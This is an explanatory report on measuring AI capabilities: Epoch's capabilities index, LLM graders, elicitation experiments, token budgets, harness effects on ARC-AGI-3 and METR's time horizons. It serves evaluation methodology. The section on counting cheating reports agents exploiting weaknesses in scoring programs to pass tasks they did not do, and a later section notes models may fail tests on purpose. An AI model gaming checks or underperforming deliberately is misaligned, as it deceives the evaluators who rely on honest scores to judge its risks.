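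Here σ is the same logistic function as in the one-parameter model. A benchmark whose items all have similar difficulty has a steep slope, so it separates models well within a narrow range of capability. A benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard items covers a broader range but separates models less sharply at any one point. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling, which builds uncertainty into its estimates.

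Epoch AI set the scale of its capabilities index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. The same ECI value implies different scores on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, an index value of about 142. The model scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, about three index points lower, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

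The index makes a long record of progress possible, but a given value has little practical meaning on its own. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with METR's time horizon, which expresses ability in human working time. Epoch does not tie its scale to an outside quantity like this, so it can include benchmarks that lack one. A government could use the index to see whether progress had accelerated, but it could not set a safety threshold of, say, 160 without first finding out what models at that level can do.

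A single number also hides specialised ability. Epoch AI warns that a model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so a model trained for biology could be dangerous without ranking highly. Testing models under unequal conditions can also distort the index, since a favourable scaffold would look like greater capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's post about the work, calls it an early attempt and lists fairer score comparisons among the improvements still needed.

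### Too few models

The standard tools for fitting these statistical models were developed for testing people. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far more items and far fewer test-takers than tests for people do. The abilities of AI models may also be skewed or fall into clusters.

A question's difficulty is hard to estimate precisely from a small number of test-takers. Suppose the tester already knows each test-taker's ability, and each has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With 5,000 students, the standard error of the question's difficulty is about 0.03 units on the one-parameter scale. With 22 models and one trial each, it is about 0.43 units, and an error of that size would change a predicted 50% chance of success to 61%. In practice the tester also has to estimate the abilities, and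 perhaps each question's discrimination, which adds uncertainty.

Jiang and colleagues tested the problem by simulation, so that they knew the true values. They took item characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial results under three versions of item response theory. They then ran four estimation methods, from traditional maximum likelihood to a neural network, across 18,000 sets of conditions. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that remained practical sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

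These simulations may understate the difficulty because their artificial results came from item response models, whereas real results may not fit any such model. The findings do not undermine every use of the method. The Epoch index estimates the difficulty of 41 benchmarks rather than thousands of individual questions, so it avoids the worst imbalance between items and models, though clustered abilities could still affect it. The greatest risk is in using a handful of models to select "good" questions and then trusting the resulting ranking. If all the models have answered the same items, testers can at least check the ranking against plain scores.

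### One ability or several

The Epoch index rests on the assumption that one general capability explains most differences between models. Zhu provides some evidence for this, finding that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in models' scores across 12 benchmarks. But this result might reflect model size instead of a general ability, because larger models tend to do better at most things.

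In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) examined this possibility using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is a stand-in for model size.

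Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size an input. Size influences several capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each task has its own error. The model also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between capability and score. It finds three main factors, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation:

- Simple tasks such as counting objects and reading dates load most strongly on the largest factor.
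- Tasks that need a feel for meaning, such as detecting sarcasm, load on the next.
- The smallest of the three mainly affects tasks in which the model must keep track of several steps.

This description is more informative than a single score, but the evidence that model size produced the dominant factor is mixed. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the analysis gave nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation, so the rescaling itself may have split up the dominant factor. Size also accounted for only about 47% of the variation in that factor. After Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that did better than their size predicted on one task still tended to do so on others.

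Including size improved two measures that combine fit with a penalty for complexity, but measures without that penalty were slightly better when size was left out. Kearns also withheld each task in turn and predicted models' scores on it. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method that extracts capabilities without allowing for error in individual tasks. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task, "Temporal sequences".

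Zhu's results complicate this further, because a similar rescaling of the scores made the single component larger. But the methods differ. Zhu's 79.4% comes from principal component analysis, which puts as much variation as possible into the first component, while factor analysis can spread the same variation over several factors. Both results are compatible with a strong general tendency and some narrower abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, takes this approach, giving each test-taker four abilities. One reason it gives is that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which makes a single scale of difficulty doubtful once people are included.

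Kearns's method would be hard to apply to current frontier models because their developers often keep the necessary facts secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no public estimate of training computation, another measure of scale, for 19 of the 27 closed models in the sample, including all those from 2026. For now, a general index is useful for following overall progress, but a decision about cybersecurity or biology should rest on tests in that field.

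### Grading by language models

All these methods depend on correct marks. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark automatically, but essays, medical advice and agents' work are not. Testers often have a language model grade them, which is much cheaper than hiring experts. Adding items or trials reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to consistent mistakes in grading.

The basic check on a grader is to have people label a sample of answers and compare the grader's decisions with theirs. A single agreement figure can mislead. If 90% of the answers are right, a grader that passes everything will agree with perfect human labels 90% of the time while catching no errors. Testers should report separately how many right answers the grader passes and how many wrong answers it fails.

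Chance-corrected statistics deal with part of this problem. Cohen's kappa, for two graders, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers and agree on 90% of them. If they decided independently, they would agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. If one of them instead passed every answer, kappa would be zero.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. Three of the four coders were language models, though agreement among the coders on this question was high.

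The right statistic for measuring agreement between graders depends on how the grading is arranged. Cohen's kappa suits two fixed graders who both mark every item. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa for pass-or-fail marks from three or more graders, and Krippendorff's alpha when graders use a graded scale or some marks are missing. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can be deployed. These are reasonable starting points, but the acceptable level should also depend on which mistakes the grader makes, because missing dangerous answers in a safety test is worse than raising too many false alarms.

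Agreement among language models grading answers is not evidence that they are right, because they may share a bias, such as a preference for long, confident answers. Using graders from different developers reduces this risk, but testers still need human labels, and even experts can be wrong on hard questions.

Once testers know a grader's error rates, they can correct the score. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the grader passes and *t* the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true score is *p*, the grader will report:

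observed score = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (observed score + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 70% of all answers, and that it passes 95% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones. The corrected score is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.75, or about 67%. Of every 300 answers, about 200 are right, and the grader passes 190 of them. It also passes 20 of the 100 wrong answers, for a total of 210 passes, or 70%.

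The correction removes the average bias but adds uncertainty. If people checked only 100 right answers and 50 wrong ones to estimate the two rates, those estimates alone would give the corrected score a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. This is larger than the 2.4 points from sampling items and trials in the 200-item example, so having people check more answers could make the score more precise than running more tests would.

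A grader's error rates can also differ between models. If it marks 80% of one model's wrong answers as wrong but only 70% of another's, perhaps because the other model writes more persuasively, two models with a true score of 67% will appear to score 70% and 73%. Costa also cites evidence that changing the grading model can change the score for the same set of answers. Testers should therefore use the same grader throughout a comparison and measure its error rates separately for each model.

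## Experiments on drawing out a model's full ability

A precise and correctly graded score can still be far too low, because it depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. Costa puts this in an equation, which in simplified form is:

score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + chance error

The function h represents one version of one benchmark. More trials can reduce random error, and human labels can correct for the judge's errors. The tester chooses the protocol (the prompt, tools and scaffold) and the computing budget, and changing these can shift the same model's score by tens of points.

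### What testers can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Testers can remove ambiguities, add worked examples or ask the model to break a problem into steps. They can also give the model tools, such as a command line or internet access. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists more elaborate options, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, or having copies of the model criticise each other's work.

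Several settings control how much work the model does. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long they think before they answer or act. A token budget caps the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can read and write during a task. Testers also decide how many attempts the model gets.

The scaffold determines what information an agent keeps. A long task can produce more text than fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Some scaffolds then delete the oldest text, while others replace it with a summary, a method developers call compaction.

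The company that hosts a model can also affect its ability. It may offer a shorter context window, or store the model's weights at lower precision to save money. Testers can catch some of these problems by first reproducing a published score, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Safeguards can lower a capability score because a model gets no credit for a task it refuses, even if it could do it. When AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its agent tests, it found both refusals and faulty use of tools. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the model, while testing with them off gives a better idea of what an attacker could do after defeating them.

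Fine-tuning changes the model itself through a short period of extra training on specialised examples. It usually costs far less than the original training, but outside testers can do it only if they have the developer's permission or the model's weights are public.

AISI says that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports similar figures, using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power *C* performs as well with an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with *C′*, the gain is *C′/C*. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about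 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some were above 20. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. One method of training models to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on that skill and no gain on many other language tests. Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models, which now often reason step by step without being prompted to. The survey is good evidence that elicitation could make a large difference in 2023, but a tester should not expect the same multiplier from a current model.

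### Tuning without overfitting

AISI published its elicitation protocol in July 2025 because its teams were running these experiments inconsistently. The protocol is a checklist. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They find and fix glaring failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report changes that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

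Trying many settings creates a risk of overfitting, which means choosing settings that suit the particular test items or scored well on them by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and the model has a 50% chance of solving every item with every prompt. The prompts are equally good, but the highest-scoring one will score about 63% on average. If the tester reports that score, the model will look about 13 percentage points better than it is.

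The way to avoid this error is to calculate the final score on items that played no part in the tuning. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommended dividing a benchmark into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of about 2–5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers
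- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of the remaining 20–30%, for the final score only

In the example above, the winning prompt's score would drop to about 50% on the evaluation set. The tester should look at the evaluation items only after choosing the settings, because tuning again afterwards would turn them into another tuning set.

The split also makes the final score less precise. In the earlier 200-item example with one trial per item, keeping only 50 items for the final score would double the standard error of generalised accuracy, to 5.7 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items in each set usually matters more. With a benchmark of several thousand items, a tester could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the evaluation.

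Testers still need a way to handle failures that first appear in the final test. Guidelines from METR (2024) distinguish "spurious" failures from real ones. If a failure is spurious, such as a crash in the testing software, the tester may repair it and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. Testers should make a good-faith effort to fix real weaknesses during tuning, but they must not correct any that remain in the final test. This is sensible, although it gives testers some room to label a failure spurious because they would rather not report it, so they should publish both the original and the repaired score.

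Too little effort can lead to the opposite error, underestimating the model. A tester who uses one untested prompt and a small budget will not overfit, but may report that a model cannot do something that a determined user could get it to do in an afternoon.

### Larger token budgets

The best evidence on the effect of too little effort in testing comes from computer hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction to help agents keep track of long runs. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than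 older ones.

AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The Decoder reports a similar result from a separate study by Lyptus Research, which estimated GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

Testers can measure an agent's success rate at many token budgets without running a separate experiment for each. If an agent solves a task after 7 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at any budget below 7 million and a success at any budget above it. Combining many runs gives a curve of success rate against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what that set-up can achieve.

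McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On five of the benchmarks, they ran the same six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with a single simple scaffold. The table compares results at the largest budget testers typically use with results at the largest budget in the study, with gains averaged over the six models.

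| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

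Token budgets matter for programming, even though the gains on the two programming benchmarks were small. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post about this work, reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Typical programming tests already allow enough tokens to capture most of this gain. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within its small typical budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

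The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others. The study used only 12 problems, so each problem counts for more than eight percentage points, and the gain varied widely between models.

Harder tasks need larger token budgets. In AISI's analysis of programming and hacking tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a skilled person a minute, and millions on work that takes an hour. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

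The token budget can also distort measurements of progress. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a leading model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure warrants some caution because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI had said in May takes a person 12 hours. The larger budget also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper.

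A government or a large laboratory can afford such tests. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. To find a sensible limit, testers can calculate the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $1 each and one succeeds, the cost per success is $20. With a larger budget, 20 attempts might cost $6 each and produce ten successes, for $12 per success. At some point the cost per success rises again, because the extra money only prolongs attempts that will fail anyway.

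A safety test may need to continue past the budget at which a user's cost per success is lowest, because a rich attacker may be willing to pay far more per success. Some questions can be answered with a smaller budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) reports that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. However, new models also solved new tasks, and these were hard to predict from limited data.

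### Several attempts and pass@k

A tester can also spend a larger budget on separate attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 20% chance each time, ten attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

This calculation applies to a single item and can go badly wrong if the tester uses a benchmark's average score. Suppose a model scores 20% on average. If it has a 20% chance on every item, its pass@10 is 89%. If it always solves a fifth of the items and never solves the others, its pass@10 is still 20%. Testers therefore need repeated trials of each item. When *c* out of *n* trials succeed, the usual estimate for that item is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain a success:

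pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With two successes in ten trials, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so pass@5 is about 78%.

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a success and failures do little harm. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and prove them correct. Software can check the proofs, so a user can run many attempts and keep one that works. A hacker who needs to break into a system only once can also try many times, unless the failed attempts alert the defenders.

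Pass@k is misleading when nobody can tell which attempt is right. A patient who receives ten different diagnoses is poorly served even if one of them is correct. It also rewards guessing. Random guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions have a pass@10 of 94%. A company that wants an agent to handle every customer correctly needs to know how often all the attempts succeed, which is a much stricter test.

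McFadyen and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiment. Their agents could submit many answers during a run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right, even when the agent had no way of knowing which. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

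Feedback also changes what a test measures. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points when the models received no feedback, and by 25.2 points when the tester told them whether each answer was right. The larger gain would be realistic for a programmer with good automated tests, but not for a scholar working on an open question.

Extra attempts help less when they share a fixed token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. The ten short runs did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) but only slightly better on FrontierMath (65% against 63%). GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. A tester should therefore publish both the number of attempts and the total token budget, since a high pass@10 may come from using ten times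 as many tokens.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Changing the scaffold can matter even more than the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score reflects how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's low score to the harness, or scaffold. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,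 and the model produced about one-sixth as much text.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, but the organisation behind the benchmark later obtained a similar one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 tests of a newer model on semi-private games. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The "provider adapter" used OpenAI's system for preserving private reasoning and compacting long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

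| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the adapter, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% and cost less to achieve. The effect of reasoning effort clearly depended on the harness. Changing the effort shifted the score by 45 points with the standard harness but only about three with the adapter, partly because scores with the adapter were already close to the maximum. A tester who tried only the standard harness might have concluded that Astra needs a great deal of reasoning to play these games, when it mostly needed access to its earlier reasoning.

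Readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Astra is still far ahead, but part of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

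### One procedure for all models, or the best effort for each

The ARC-AGI-3 results raise a wider dispute about whether testers should treat every model identically or get the best out of each one.

Supporters of a fixed procedure can point out that it limits the tester's influence. If one team spends a month tuning its favourite model and an hour on a rival, the scores will partly reflect that difference in effort. Other researchers can also repeat a fixed procedure and apply it to a new model without deciding how much tuning would be fair. ARC Prize also uses its standard harness because it wants to know whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. It argues that a future system with human-like general ability should be able to solve the games that way.

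Fixed settings are especially useful for tracking progress over time. AISI has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running measurements of hacking ability, even though it knows the cap lowers scores. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports AISI's finding that without the cap, success rates on its current tasks would be too high to calculate time horizons.

Supporters of best effort reply that identical settings are not neutral. A harness that discards private reasoning does more damage to a model trained to rely on it. In *WybeCoder*, dividing a programming problem among several agents improved Gemini 3's results by a wide margin, but GPT-5 and two Claude models did better with a single agent working step by step. Using either design for every model would therefore have favoured some models over others. A fixed budget can do the same, because newer models tend to make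 better use of a large one.

Best effort is also closer to how models are used in practice. Companies adapt their software to the model they have bought, and a criminal would have no reason to use a standard harness. AISI's protocol suggests matching the elicitation to the skills, knowledge and resources of different attackers. An amateur might only be able to improve the prompts, while a well-funded group could build a custom scaffold and run many agents.

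Whether to use a fixed procedure or best effort depends on the purpose of the test. A fixed procedure is better for measuring a trend, if the budget is large enough for the newest models. Best effort is better for deciding whether a model could be dangerous, because the danger depends on what a capable attacker could achieve. Buyers should test the model in the set-up they plan to use. The Network takes a similar view, and adds that testers should keep the same scoring rules and graders even when they adapt the prompts.

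Some testers have the resources to do both. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both harnesses. McFadyen and colleagues and *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of methods for improving agents, recommend reporting performance over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. METR (2026) adds that a single score is enough when extra spending makes little difference. Testers could also give every model the same amount of tuning, such as two days of staff time and 50 trial runs, instead of the same settings. This would allow for differences between models while limiting favouritism.

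### What a failure can show

In elicitation experiments, success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. If an agent breaks into a test system without cheating or remembering the answer, it has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused the task, had a poor scaffold or even failed on purpose.

A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if the test was likely to reveal that ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test would reveal it 60% of the time if the model had it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.50), or about 29%. If the test would have revealed the ability 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Testers rarely know how likely a test is to reveal an ability.

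A budget curve that levels off is some evidence that the model has reached its limit, and AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. But the scaffold may also cause a plateau. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that decides what to work on next in a separate step, using three frontier models on four benchmarks. The agent often kept improving at budgets where a more direct design had stopped improving. A tester who finds a plateau should therefore try at least one very different scaffold before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

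Failure on a long task can also be hard to interpret because the agent may never reach the part the task is meant to test. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial control equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. Starting some runs after the first stage would test that ability more directly.

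Even a thorough search covers only the methods available at the time. AISI lists new agent frameworks and elicitation methods among its reasons for retesting models after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability that testers consider dangerous. The buffer should be larger when further elicitation effort is still raising scores. It should also be larger when developers have made the model's weights public, because they cannot withdraw the model if someone later finds a better way to use it.

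## Tasks timed against human workers

A percentage score describes a model's results on one set of items but gives little idea of how much work the model could take on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced a scale based on working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need much less time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

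### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first collects computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. One of the longer tasks, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write software that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies while avoiding duplicates. Experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

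METR then hires professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that people typically make about four attempts per task. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

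Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and uses a small set of practice tasks to fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six separate times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

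Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which P is 50%), and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%. The curve comes from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the task difficulty.

### A worked example

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so b × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. This gives b ≈ 0.41. For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes:

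P = 1/(1 + exp(−0.41 × log₂(289/480))) ≈ 43%

The table repeats the calculation for other lengths, and for an imaginary model with twice the horizon and the same value of b.

| Length of task for a person | Claude Opus 4.5 | Model with twice the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 79% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 43% |

These percentages, including the 43% for eight-hour tasks, come from a fitted curve rather than from counting successes on a large number of tasks of that length. The curve also averages over tasks that may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a particular two-hour task,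 a second attempt may therefore fail too.

### Human time and percentage scores

A percentage score means little unless the reader knows the mix of tasks. In the table, the same model would score 85% on a benchmark of 15-minute tasks and 33% on one of 16-hour tasks, but its horizon would be 289 minutes in both cases if the curve is right. Testers can therefore add longer tasks as models improve and still compare new results with old ones, whereas a percentage score stops being useful near 100%.

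But horizons can make modest gains look dramatic. In the table, doubling the horizon adds four to ten percentage points, depending on task length. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only the doubling may expect too much of the model.

Multiplying human time by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Its more flexible curves also predicted withheld results better than the standard method did.

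### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

Testers can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails enough of the tasks. If it passes most of the longest ones, the data give a lower bound on its horizon but barely constrain the upper bound. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval on the original suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With the same b, those limits imply a success rate of 30% to 64% on eight-hour tasks. The larger suite narrowed the interval to 170 to 729 minutes, with a new estimate of 320 minutes.

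The problem returned with the next models. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. An apparent acceleration based on these two models could be real or noise.

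Changes to the suite also affect the results. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered an early GPT-4's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. As a result, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Costa compared seven models measured on both suites and found that the new one widens the differences between them. A model with twice another's horizon on the old suite would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. Seven models are too few to estimate this relationship precisely, but old and new figures should not be combined in one trend as if they came from the same test.

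Errors in the analysis can also bias the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This change is small compared with the width of the intervals, but unlike random noise, the mistake had consistently pushed the recent estimates upward.

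### How to count cheating

Some agents cheat by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's reviewers examine suspicious runs and change the score where necessary, but the rule for scoring cheating can determine the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the rule it used.

The estimates differ so much partly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. With Claude Opus 4.5's value of b, raising the success rate at a given length from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon. A few disputed runs on the longest tasks can therefore move the estimate by many hours.

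Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut first. It makes sense for a buyer to count the run as a failure, because the work remains undone. Someone assessing danger would want the range of scores the two rules give, since the lowest may understate what the model could do without a shortcut. Any comparison between models should apply the same rule to each model.

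### METR's longer tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". In November, METR published results from harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

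Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If both figures are right, the growth METR measured earlier has continued. However, the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. Timing several experts on a week-long task would take weeks of skilled work, so errors in these estimates are now harder to detect.

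Models did worse on the tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not find any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week time horizon on software tasks therefore does not imply that a model could run a week-long research project, which would include deciding what to study.

### Horizons for hacking

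AISI calculates its horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. Like METR, it now has too few long tasks, since its 14-hour estimate with the larger token budget is longer than its longest task.

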